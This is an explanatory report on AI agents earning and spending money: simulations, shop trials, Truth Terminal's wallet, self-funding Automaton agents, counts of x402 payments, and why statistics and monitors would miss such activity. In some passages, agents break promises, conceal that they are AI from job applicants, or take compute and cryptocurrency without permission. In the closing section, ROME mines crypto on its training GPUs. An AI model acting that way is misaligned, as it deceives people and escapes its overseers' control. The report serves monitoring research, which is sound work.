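Each of these agents was told to make a profit. In the August preprint *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked whether agents would trade with one another without being told to. They put six identical agents in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of "energy" and used 3 units a day to stay active, plus 0.08 each time it called its language model. An agent with no energy left was out of the simulation.

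Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, each worth 14, 22 or 34 units. Only three puzzles were available each day. The agents could also send messages, hold elections and give energy to one another, but their instructions included no recommended economic or social strategy.

In a first trial without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but transferred no energy. Zhang and Shang then ran 12 worlds with puzzles, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. The agents in these worlds made 86 transfers, some of them loans. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that could not have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers, so scarcity and paid work did not always lead to exchange.

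The experiment also tested how political power affected the distribution of energy. In half of these worlds, the agents elected a leader who decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, they elected a leader in the same way, but the computer gave out the puzzles at random. Giving the leader control over the puzzles increased energy inequality by 0.085 on an index from 0 to 1, but it also reduced the number of days on which puzzles went unassigned. The increase in inequality only just met the statistical threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

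In further runs, removing the instruction to survive barely changed how often agents helped one another. When running out of energy no longer had any consequences, transfers fell from 41 to one, but the agents kept competing for puzzles and trading votes for access to them.

However, like Mona, these agents spent more on running the model than they earned. Across the 12 worlds they earned 944 units, while their 18,349 model calls cost about 1,468. The average agent lasted about 11 days, whereas an agent that did nothing would have lasted 12. Helping a neighbour could postpone a failure, but a group that spends more than it earns eventually runs out of money, however its members share it.

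A simulation like this is useful for showing what causes a behaviour, because researchers can change one rule and rerun it. It cannot show that agents would find paying customers, since the designers supplied the work and guaranteed payment for correct answers. The agents also did not have to invent trade, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing about loans, elections and broken promises, and the simulation gave them a built-in way to transfer energy.

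In the study, the agents' messages alone did not show what they had agreed and done. A search of the messages found 169 apparent promises, but these included requests and hypothetical remarks. Zhang and Shang had to match the messages to votes, puzzle assignments and transfers, and they had all these records in one place. Monitoring would be harder in the real economy, where an email provider would hold the messages and a bank would hold the payments, and neither would normally see both.

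### From a supervised shop to unsupervised earning

The real-money trials gave agents a lot of support that an agent acting alone would lack. Andon signed the lease, supplied the money and legally employed the staff. An agent without an owner would first need a bank account, and the bank would ask who owned it. The agent would also have to survive its mistakes without a sponsor. Andon Market can lose money for months because its founders want to learn from it and plan to keep it open for the full three years. An ordinary landlord or supplier would have no reason to be so patient.

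The office trials may have exaggerated both the demand for the agent's products and the losses from dishonest customers. Some customers bought things because an AI was selling them, and Anthropic's employees were not a typical market for metal cubes. The employees and the Wall Street Journal's reporters also tried much harder to trick the agent than most shoppers would.

In other ways, the trials probably understate what an agent could earn. A shop is a poor fit for software because it needs rent, shelves and staff, and Petersson says that agents do better in simpler operations. An agent that chose its own business might sell something online and avoid most of these costs, although the weak results on freelance work suggest that this is not easy either. The trials also limited agents to a few machines or a single shop, so a successful agent could not have expanded very far.

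Andon and Anthropic also could not let their agents commit fraud, so their shops' losses are weak evidence of how profitable dishonest agents could be. An agent acting alone might have no such limit, and the simulated price agreements suggest that some models will break promises when doing so is profitable. However, cheating a simulated competitor is very different from stealing from real people, who can call their bank.

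Typical results can also mislead. Suppose 999 agents out of 1,000 lose money and close, while one finds a business that earns more than twice what it costs to run. That agent could soon pay for copies of itself, and if the copies earned as much as the original, the failures would stop mattering. A handful of published trials could easily miss such an agent, so they are better evidence that most agents cannot yet support themselves than that none can.

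Nobody had to detect any of these businesses. Andon's researchers read Luna's messages to its staff, and screens in the shop show its sales to the dollar. Outsiders who dealt with Luna knew less. It hired painters it found online, instructed them by phone and paid them. It did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. Luna told one applicant that it had no face only after the applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off.

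In September 2026 Andon announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with access to email, a phone and banking. It is still a research preview with a waiting list. Its users would supply the legal identity and bank account, as Andon did for Luna, so the help given in the trials would be normal for these businesses. But researchers would not necessarily read every message, as they did in the trials.

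## AI agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets

An agent without a backer to lend it a name and a bank account could hold cryptocurrency much more easily than ordinary money, because a program can generate the keys to a new wallet in under a second without giving anyone a name or date of birth. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for lasting independence, because nobody can disable one at the level of the network. But the companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can freeze the coins at a particular address, so an agent that keeps its savings in them still depends on the issuer.

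Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. A stranger can therefore watch an agent's balance change, which wouldn't be possible with an ordinary bank account. However, the ledger identifies the two sides of a payment only by their addresses, which are long strings of characters. It doesn't show whether a person or a program approved the payment, or whether a person approved it on a program's advice. The decision-maker is therefore harder to identify than with a bank account, since a bank at least knows its customer's name.

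### Truth Terminal

The best-known agent with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey put on the social network X in June 2024, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. Ayrey made it by further training Llama, a freely downloadable model, on his own conversations with Claude. It posted crude jokes and promoted an invented religion based on an obscene internet picture.

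The bot's first money was a gift of $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He negotiated with it in public in July, and the bot's posts included requests for its own processor, money for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", as International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* recounts. Burt Helm, who profiled Ayrey for The Information, took the gift as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project.

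The larger sums came from speculation. On 10 October somebody launched GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency whose price depends on the popularity of a joke, in this case Truth Terminal's religion). The coin's supporters asked the bot for a wallet address and sent it about 1.93 million coins, and the bot endorsed GOAT to its followers. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, reports that the price reached 52 cents on 20 October, making the bot's coins worth $1 million.

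The bot could not spend any of it. Ayrey said he managed the wallet himself, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* confirms that the bot had no power to sign transactions. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, which Lazar calls pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. On 23 October, the head of Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, offered the bot a wallet that its creator would not manage, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto*.

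Ayrey also had a good deal of control over what the bot posted. He filtered out racist material and chose which posts it replied to. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says that the model wrote all of its own posts, but he also describes choosing among the continuations it produced. That choice could let him steer the account without writing the posts himself.

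Outsiders could see the wallet but not this arrangement. On 21 October GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to 21 cents, after a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts led some holders to suspect that a human was writing them, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. The bot's coins, which anyone could count exactly, were worth about $405,000 at that price. The holders were judging who ran the account by its spelling, which is a poor test because language models also make spelling mistakes. Even Arkham (2024), a company that analyses blockchain records, described the bot as "creating a wallet", which doesn't fit Ayrey's account.

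People noticed the money within a few days. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* valued the wallet at more than $500,000 the week after GOAT's launch. The public learned who controlled the wallet from Ayrey, about 11 days after the launch. GOAT's creator, who stayed anonymous, gave no such explanation.

Truth Terminal's influence on the market was probably more independent than its wallet. GOAT's total value peaked at $1.3 billion, and Fartcoin, another coin inspired by the bot's posts, reached $2.4 billion, according to Pirate Wires' *The First AI Meme God*. The posts helped move these prices without any payment from the wallet, so someone watching only the wallet would have missed most of the bot's economic effect. But it's hard to say whose influence this was, because Ayrey selected material and strangers pushed the bot towards their own coins.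 Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave.

### The value of a token and the money in a wallet

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. GOAT's market value was $413 million when it traded at 39 cents, so there were about 1.06 billion coins. Truth Terminal had about one in every 550. When the price was 85 cents, GOAT's market value was almost $900 million and the bot's share was worth about $1.6 million.

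Selling that share might bring in much less, because a large sale lowers the price. Many small tokens trade against a pool that contains both the token and another currency. In the most common design, someone who sells n coins to a pool of X coins and Y dollars receives, before fees:

proceeds = Y × n / (X + n)

Suppose the price is 50 cents, so 1.93 million coins have a nominal value of $965,000. Selling them into a hypothetical pool of 10 million coins and $5 million would raise about $809,000. Selling them into a hypothetical pool of 1 million coins and $500,000 would raise only $329,000 and push the price down to 6 cents. Lazar thought that by late October 2024 GOAT had enough traders for the bot to turn a good part of its paper wealth into cash.

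Fans searching old conversations between two AI models found an outline for a coin called SCOOP, whose imaginary founder wanted half of the supply. They created the coin and sent the requested share to the AI bot Truth Terminal. Blockworks reports that this share was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. To sell the whole share, the bot would have needed buyers for as many coins as everyone else held combined. Its wallet also contained over 300 other tokens, most of them with no real value. People sent them as cheap advertising, because anyone who looked up the famous wallet would see their coin.

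Some of the paper wealth did become spendable in January 2025. Ayrey announced a foundation, with a finance committee, to hold the wallet's assets, and on 21 January the foundation privately sold some of the Fartcoin. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), the buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the price. The foundation could then afford to hire staff, make grants and buy processors. It took a committee of people to turn the tokens into money, and people could also have refused to sell or stopped paying for the bot.

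Other AI tokens also rose steeply, including that of ai16z, an investment fund in which token holders could suggest investments but an agent made all the decisions. *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto* (Fodouop and Ndiaye, 2025) reports that the token's market value rose from about $20 million in November 2024 to nearly $1.8 billion by the end of December. Speculators set this value by trading the token, so it does not mean that the agent had $1.8 billion to invest.

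### Agents that pay for their own servers

The agents of 2026 are closer to being self-sustaining. In February the developer Sigil Wen presented Automaton, a free program that gives an AI model a wallet and stablecoins. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) explains that the agent can rent servers, buy web addresses and pay for its own model through x402, a payment protocol for software, without a human approving each step. It can also edit its own code and switch to a newer model. It is meant to earn enough to cover its own running costs.

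A person still has to start the agent. According to the set-up instructions for Conway Research's *automaton*, a program generates the wallet and then asks for a name, a first set of instructions and the address of the agent's creator. The wallet's keys are created on a machine that the user or a hosting company controls, so either could probably copy them.

The company behind Conway Cloud, where many of these agents are meant to run, could also intervene. Wen says he bought the servers, so he could presumably switch them off. According to a post on OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, Conway's private server also keeps the accounts and checks the transactions. If so, Conway could stop an agent from buying anything through its system, even if the agent still had money. This control may not last, because the agent's code is public and somebody could adapt it to use other suppliers.

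Establishing how much these agents earn is much harder. Tiphis wrote *Surviving as an AI Agent* in the voice of "Fortune Cat", an agent said to have run on Conway Cloud for over 230 hours while paying for its own computing power. At the earlier figure of a dollar an hour, that would cost about $230, which an owner could have deposited on the first day. To show that an agent supports itself, someone would need evidence that its income came from customers.

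The public ledger can show that an agent ran out of money more easily than it can show that the agent earned enough to support itself. A payment from a customer looks the same as a top-up from the owner, and an owner with a second wallet could pose as a customer. An investigator might trace both wallets to a common source, but would need to know who controlled that source.

### The definition of a self-sovereign agent

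Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and allocates the resources it needs to run, and that plans, decides and acts online without needing ongoing human involvement. They set four conditions, which the two best-documented cases only partly meet.

| Condition | Truth Terminal | Agents running Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence: it works without real-time human oversight | Partly. The model wrote posts, but Ayrey filtered and selected them | Yes by design, once a person has set it up |
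| Resource autonomy: it gets, manages and spends enough to keep running | No. It received gifts, and people controlled the spending | It can spend, but lasting income from customers is unproven |
| Persistence: it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down | No. Ayrey ran it | Weak while it depends on Conway's servers |
| Adaptive capability: it changes its methods or tools to keep performing | Little sign of this | It can edit its code, but whether this keeps it profitable is unproven |

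Qu and colleagues treat Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete, as early, partial examples. They find that most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically memecoins, so a change in one platform's policy could end that income. They also note that no comprehensive test measures an agent's revenue and costs together. On long tasks, an early mistake can affect every later step, and an agent that rewrites itself may lose abilities it already had.

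They nevertheless expect fully self-sovereign agents soon. They argue that an agent would only need to be profitable in one narrow field or some of the time, not good at business in general. They also think that control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer without preventing them. This seems right, but how rare the agents are would strongly affect whether their activity becomes large. A few agents that each earn a few hundred dollars a week would earn little in total unless they could multiply.

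If agents did multiply, the arrangement of their wallets would affect how easily anyone could trace them. Copies might share one wallet with their developer, keep their own wallets and send the developer part of the surplus, or keep everything. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear before the third because developers profit from them. Both would leave useful evidence. For example, hundreds of wallets paying the same address would stand out on a public ledger. A developer who shared a wallet with the agents could also restrain them by withdrawing the money. Agents that kept everything would leave neither regular payments to a developer nor a shared wallet to trace.

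### Identifying the people first

Fodouop and Ndiaye propose that regulators first make sure they can identify crypto agents and the people who deploy them, and leave most other rules until later. Any agent that can use a wallet, trade or launch tokens would have to be traceable to at least one organisation led by humans. A developer who created an agent on a platform such as Coinbase's would register its purpose, abilities and wallet address, along with the developer's own wallet address. The registration duty would also cover any agents that this agent created. The developer would stay on the register even after losing control of the agent.

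Platforms would do much of the enforcement. A platform would have legal protection if a registered agent caused harm, but might be liable if the agent was unregistered. For decentralised finance, where software handles trades and loans in place of a company, Fodouop and Ndiaye suggest coded identifiers instead of full customer identification. These would preserve privacy but still let investigators link an agent to a person.

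A register of agents' addresses could be more powerful with cryptocurrency than with bank accounts. Because the ledger is public, a regulator with the register could add up the agents' balances every day, including those of thousands of agents too small to attract attention on their own. No bank could do this for agents that used many banks. Automaton already asks each user for a creator's address, so some of the information would be easy to collect. But an address doesn't reveal its owner's name, and a user who wanted to stay hidden could enter a newly created address.

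The whole proposal has the same problem. Ayrey spoke openly about his project and would have been easy to register, but GOAT's creator might never have come forward. Fodouop and Ndiaye accept that openly available code will let people create agents with no platform to enforce the rules. Lazar is more doubtful and expects agents to be very hard to identify. He thinks capable agents with capable human helpers would find ways around limits on their transactions, and prefers open research and small early shocks that expose weaknesses in institutions.

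Even regulators who have the right address may lack the legal power to act against it. Fodouop and Ndiaye discuss Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the service's unchangeable software was not the property of any foreign person or entity, so the Treasury could not use its sanctions powers to block it. An agent built into unchangeable software could raise the same difficulty. Mixing also means that a public ledger doesn't always leave a clear trail.

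### Are these agents mostly promotions?

A sceptic could say that there is little to detect, because most "autonomous" crypto agents are promotions run by people. Fodouop and Ndiaye cite an analyst known as ZachXBT, who said that 99% of AI agent tokens are scams. This suggests that a token's popularity is poor evidence of what its agent can do. It does not mean that 99% of agents are fake, since a real agent can have a fraudulent token and some agents have no token.

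Truth Terminal mostly supports the sceptic. A person held its keys, strangers created its coin, and many of its gifts were advertisements. The main counterpoint is that the model wrote the posts that attracted the money. The evidence for Sovra, an AI cartoonist, is weaker. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* presents it as proof that an agent that supports itself "already exists", but EigenCloud built Sovra and has an interest in saying so. Fortune Cat's story is similarly unverified. Automaton is harder to dismiss because anyone can inspect and run its code, but its creator also owns servers that its agents rent.

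People have a financial reason to exaggerate an agent's independence. GOAT lost more than half its value when holders suspected a human author, so they had apparently valued it because they believed there wasn't one. Claiming that an agent is independent might also help in court. Fodouop and Ndiaye imagine promoters who tell an agent to "maximize profits", hoping it will defraud investors, and then deny intending fraud.

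These false claims could make a real case harder to notice, since investigators who have seen many people posing as AI agents may assume the next apparent agent is also a person. The known cases are also an unusual sample. Truth Terminal, Sovra and Automaton became known because somebody wanted attention for them. An agent that earned a steady income by selling an ordinary online service would have no token to promote, and its wallet would look like millions of others.

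## Agent payments and official statistics: what the totals show

An agent that avoids publicity might still show up in total payments or national income. If thousands of agents earned and spent money, someone compiling these totals could notice the growth without identifying any single agent. This works only if the records separate agents from other customers, and at present they mostly don't.

### How an agent pays

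Suppose a user asks an agent to keep the house stocked with dog food for at most $60 a month. This instruction is the agent's mandate, or permission to spend. *Agentic Payments* (2026), a report from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, compares such limits to a direct debit mandate. The user may choose the product and price and have the agent only send the order, or the agent may start payments on its own, for example when another program signals that stocks are low.

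The agent also needs a credential to access the money. On a card network this can be a token, a substitute card number that the card company can restrict or cancel without replacing the card. When the agent orders the dog food, the shop sends a request through the network to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and authorises the payment. The banks settle afterwards by moving the money.

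Some new card standards can identify payments that involve an agent. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge 2026) describes Google's AP2 as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. A signed copy of this authorisation, called a mandate, can accompany the payment and show the bank that an agent took part. Visa has a separate protocol that lets an agent identify itself to a shop. But an agent that controls a web browser can also type an ordinary card number into a checkout page, and the shop and the bank then receive the same details as they would from a person.

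Payments made through x402, the stablecoin protocol the Automaton agents use, don't go through a bank. Suppose an agent is buying a weather forecast that costs one cent. It requests the page, and the seller's server replies with the price and the web code 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation with its wallet keys and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

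Like other blockchain records, the resulting ledger entry doesn't show whether an agent made the payment, and a simple script that followed the same steps would leave an identical entry. The entry also doesn't mark the transfer as an x402 payment, so Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, had to infer which transfers were x402 payments from a particular kind of signed transfer and a list of known facilitators.

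| Step | Card network | x402 | Does the record show an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The user sets a purpose and limits | The owner gives instructions and puts money in a wallet | Yes, but usually only the user and the agent's provider have it |
| Credential | Card number or token | Wallet keys | Only if the token is reserved for an agent |
| Authorisation | The card issuer approves | The agent signs | On cards, only under the new standards; on x402, no |
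| Settlement | Banks move the money | A facilitator submits the transfer | No |

### The headline totals

Because x402 payments appear on public ledgers, several firms have counted them. TRM Labs, where Hodge works, counted payments on three blockchains. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a count by Keyrock, and Visa published one with the data company Artemis that excludes identified tests and "wash" activity, meaning trades that people make with themselves. The latest count, which Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, comes from the analytics firm Chainalysis and covers only Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed.

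| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs (Hodge) | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Keyrock (OpenZeppelin) | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | over $73 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa and Artemis, adjusted | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
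| Chainalysis (Grigera Naón), Base only | mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | over 138 million | not reported |

The totals are inconsistent. Keyrock found $20 million more than TRM Labs in a shorter period, so the two must have counted different things. It is also unclear whether the payments are still growing. Chainalysis's head of research told Grigera Naón that the trend was "likely to be exponential", but Ling and colleagues had counted 136.7 million payments on Base by 23 June. At the average rate in their data, about 490,000 a day, the remaining 1.3 million would have taken less than three days. Either the payments were counted differently or growth nearly stopped over the summer. Hodge also found that the number of apparent agents peaked in the middle of the year and then fell.

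All these numbers are small compared with ordinary payments. People and businesses made about 14.5 billion payments with German cards in 2025, according to the Bundesbank's *Card payments remain on an upward trend*. That is about 40 million a day, so TRM Labs' 16-month count equals about five days of German card payments. In September 2026 the Bundesbank judged that agent payments, including those on cards, had a small market share. It found that most services were at an early stage and that many of the first consumer products were tests or pilots.

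### Purchases, tests and money going in circles

Many x402 payments were not purchases. Ling and colleagues traced where the money in each wallet came from and where it went next. They called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the money stayed inside a closed group of wallets. They called it internal if the payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group but the group was not completely closed.

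| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of dollars | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21% | 54% | 82 cents |
| Internal to linked wallets | 64% | 17% | 9 cents |
| To a recipient outside the payer's known group | 15% | 29% | 63 cents |

In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. In another case, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' original funder. Ling and colleagues don't claim that every internal payment is fake, because a company that manages wallets for real customers could produce a similar pattern.

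Such payments cost almost nothing to make because the facilitators pay the network fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. Someone who wants a service to look popular can therefore add a million payments without spending much.

Dollar totals are harder to inflate by accident but can be just as misleading. If a wallet sends itself $50 a thousand times, the ledger shows $50,000 of payments, although nobody has bought anything. A few large transfers can also outweigh millions of tiny ones. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents. The typical payment may well be tiny, since Chainalysis found that over 87% were below 10 cents, but larger transfers raise the average.

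Counts and values can therefore give opposite impressions of the same activity. A million one-cent payments look like a busy market but total only $10,000. Hodge points out that this pattern can defeat ordinary financial controls, because the payments fall below nearly every value threshold and exceed nearly every count threshold.

Removing the fictitious payments leaves at most $20.3 million of genuine trade on Base over 280 days. Only $188,000 of that demonstrably went to services listed in x402's main catalogue. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, since the other recipients may include unlisted private services.

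The catalogue suggests that few sellers make a living this way. It advertised 25,163 services on Base, but they shared only 811 recipients. Of those, 249 had ever earned at least $10, and 97 had earned at least $100. Such sales would not cover the cost of an agent that took $730 a month to run, the figure used earlier, though it might also sell its services elsewhere.

Even a genuine purchase may not involve an agent. Hodge started with the $52.7 million that TRM Labs found. He removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then counted payers as possible agents if their payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. His stricter test also required months of activity, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller.

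The two tests put the agents' share between 0.6% and 7.5%, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge estimates the agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. By comparison, Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month in rent for its one shop in San Francisco.

These tests may miss many agents. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that repeatedly buys the same service at a fixed price would look like a script. His rule for removing suspicious sellers would also remove a new business run by an agent from the data, because the business would have fewer than ten customers at first. The agent would therefore be missed at the stage when it would be easiest to stop.

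Grigera Naón reports that in late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days, compared with 71% a year earlier. These changes could mean that agents are becoming established customers, but someone running hundreds of wallets in a circle would also fund them quickly and refill them often. If the wallets do belong to working agents, the refills probably come from developers, which would mean the agents still depend on their owners.

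### Tools that can pay

Payment totals show activity after it has happened. Another approach is to look at what agents could do with the tools available to them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, a much larger set than the financial tools AISI examined earlier. Developers published them between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software.

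An AI model sorted the tools into those that read information, those that help an agent reason, and those that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people each checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 81% of them. Download figures were available for about a fifth of the servers (the packages that contain the tools).

Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. They made up only 36% of published tools, so the increase came mainly from which tools people chose to install. Programs that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the increase.

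Most of this activity was in software development, which accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of tools but about 5% of downloads. Within that group, high-stakes financial jobs had an unusually large number of tools that could take actions. The number of servers that could make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

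The number of payment tools seems to have grown about as fast as the total number of tools, which rose 36-fold over the same period. This is a large increase in what agents could do with money, but it gives little reason to think that developers were especially interested in payments.

Stein distinguishes tools from actions. A download shows that someone installed a package, but the agent may never have used it. The figures also count one installation as a use of every tool in the package, so someone who only wanted to check an account balance could add to the count for transfers. But they leave out private tools and many that run on remote servers. An agent with a browser can also pay at an ordinary checkout without a payment tool, so this kind of monitoring becomes less informative about finance as general-purpose tools spread.

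The method's advantage is speed. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a built-in one and eight months before OpenAI did. Public tools might give similarly early notice of new financial uses, and AISI has worked with the Bank of England to trial this kind of monitoring. Stein warns that the method will stop working if agents begin to write their own tools as they need them.

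### What official statistics would record

Official statistics cover much more of the economy than x402 does, but they rarely record who or what made a decision. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. A bakery that drafts its adverts with a chatbot and a company whose agent manages all its purchasing can both answer yes. The survey also covers only businesses with employees, so it would exclude a business run by an agent with no staff, however much the business earned.

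National accounts, which include gross domestic product (GDP), would record an agent's income as its owner's. Statisticians assign each transaction to a unit that can own assets and take on debts in its own right, such as a household, company or government, and an AI agent legally cannot do either. The blog-writing agent earned about $200 in a week, at an assumed running cost of $168. Statisticians would count the $200 as the owner's output and subtract the $168 as bought-in services, leaving about $32 of value added. The figures would be the same if the owner had written the posts and spent $168 on other business services.

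If an AI agent's owner never declared its income, statisticians could include that income only through a general estimate of unreported activity. An agent with no owner would be even harder to account for, because nobody could say which country's economy it belonged to.

Payments that circulate between wallets without producing anything add nothing to GDP. But GDP also obscures real trade between agents. Suppose one agent sells data to another for $100, and the second uses the data to write a report that a household buys for $120. The payments total $220, but GDP rises by only $120. A long chain of agents could buy from one another without raising GDP by more than the price of the final product.

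Scale is an even bigger obstacle. In the model at the start of this report, activity counts as large at $100 million a month, or $1.2 billion a year. That is about 0.004% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, far smaller than routine revisions to GDP. Activity a hundred times larger would still be 0.4% of the economy, and nothing in the GDP total would connect it with AI.

The figures also arrive late. The first estimate of American GDP comes about a month after the end of each quarter, so a payment in early January enters a published figure almost four months later. Surveys can take longer. From 8 September to 2 December 2025, the Bundesbank collected data on how Germans pay, and the results appeared in June 2026, according to dpa's *Menschen in Deutschland zahlen überwiegend ohne Bargeld* (2026). In the six and a half months after the last interviews, an activity that doubled every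 four months would triple, and one that doubled every month would grow 90-fold.

The Bundesbank's previous survey was in 2023. If the survey keeps to a two-year cycle, a payment habit that began in January 2026 would first enter the data in late 2027 and might not appear in published results until 2028. Even then, the published categories include cash, debit cards and mobile phones, so an agent's card payment would probably look like any other card payment.

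### Would central banks notice too late?

In *To monitor an AI-driven economy*, finance professor Derek Horstmeyer argues that delays like these could mislead the US Federal Reserve. He imagines office workers who each manage several AI agents. When business slows, companies first give the agents less work and only later lay people off, so the recession may already be severe by the time unemployment rises.

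He makes a similar argument about inflation. If agents do much of the buying and pay with stablecoins, prices might change first in markets that the Federal Reserve doesn't monitor. He recommends that the Fed collect data on the price of computing power, energy use in data centres, and stablecoin transactions.

This is a prediction about an economy that doesn't exist yet, and a few thousand dollars a month of probable agent spending will not move consumer prices. The proposed indicators would also be hard to interpret. Data centres might use less power because demand had fallen or because a new model needed less computing power for the same work. But the point about timing doesn't depend on agents acting independently. If companies can cut an agent's hours overnight but need months to dismiss staff, employment figures will react later than they do now.

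Computing data is especially appealing for finding independent AI activity because an agent needs computing power even when it avoids banks. But a total would still combine the agent's computing with everyone else's, and a data centre's electricity bill cannot show whether the owner of an agent running there checks the agent's work.

### Losing influence without an event

More fundamentally, official statistics might fail because there is nothing unusual to record. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

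AI systems' economic activity could become large and hard to restrict without any system escaping, stealing or disobeying. A company lets an agent choose its suppliers because the agent is cheaper than a purchasing department. Its competitors do the same to keep up. A government that depends on taxes from these companies becomes reluctant to restrict them, and citizens who no longer earn much have less to bargain with. Each decision is lawful and may benefit whoever makes it, and GDP could rise throughout.

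Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a trigger, unlike the "state of vulnerability" that Stix and colleagues describe, in which something still has to go wrong before people lose control. There is therefore no moment when a detection lag could begin.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he doubted this would happen if developers could easily make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AI systems whether they were losing influence and how to prevent it. A capable system that served its user would presumably warn them against giving up too much influence.

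This is a good objection to the idea that people would fail to notice, but it is less convincing where they notice and cannot act alone. The owner of a small shipping firm might know that every firm would be safer if people kept control of prices, and still let an agent set the firm's prices because a rival has done so. An agent that faithfully serves the firm would recommend this. Much would depend on whether governments could set rules for all the firms at once, as they already do for workplace safety.

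Another reason for doubt is that people who own the companies that use AI might keep their influence, as shareholders have. Shareholders have long delegated decisions to managers they rarely meet, but they still receive dividends and can replace the board. People who live mainly on wages would have less protection, so this objection may show only that some people would keep their influence while others lost it.

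Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, and existing statistics could help a little. If AI replaced much paid work, wages would probably fall as a share of national income. But that share also changes with trade, union membership and the price of housing. A fall would also show only who was receiving the money, not who decided how to use it. Two companies could publish identical accounts even if one's directors rejected a fifth of their agent's proposals and the other's had rejected none for a year.

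## The 2026 incidents: how long it took to notice

In 2026 the public learned that AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and researchers linked to Alibaba had taken computing power, cryptocurrency or access to computer systems without permission. The sums were tiny, and most of the agents weren't trying to make money. But companies and outside researchers have published enough dates to work out roughly how long the developer, the victim and the public each took to notice.

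### Processors diverted to mining

ROME is an experimental agent from researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud-computing company. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes training it on practical tasks such as fixing software bugs. The agent works on each task in a separate computer environment, and automatic tests check the result. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass.

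At some point during this training, ROME began mining cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its training. Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for new coins, which turns computing power into money without a customer or a bank. Nobody had told ROME to do this and its tasks did not require it, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The researchers described it as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

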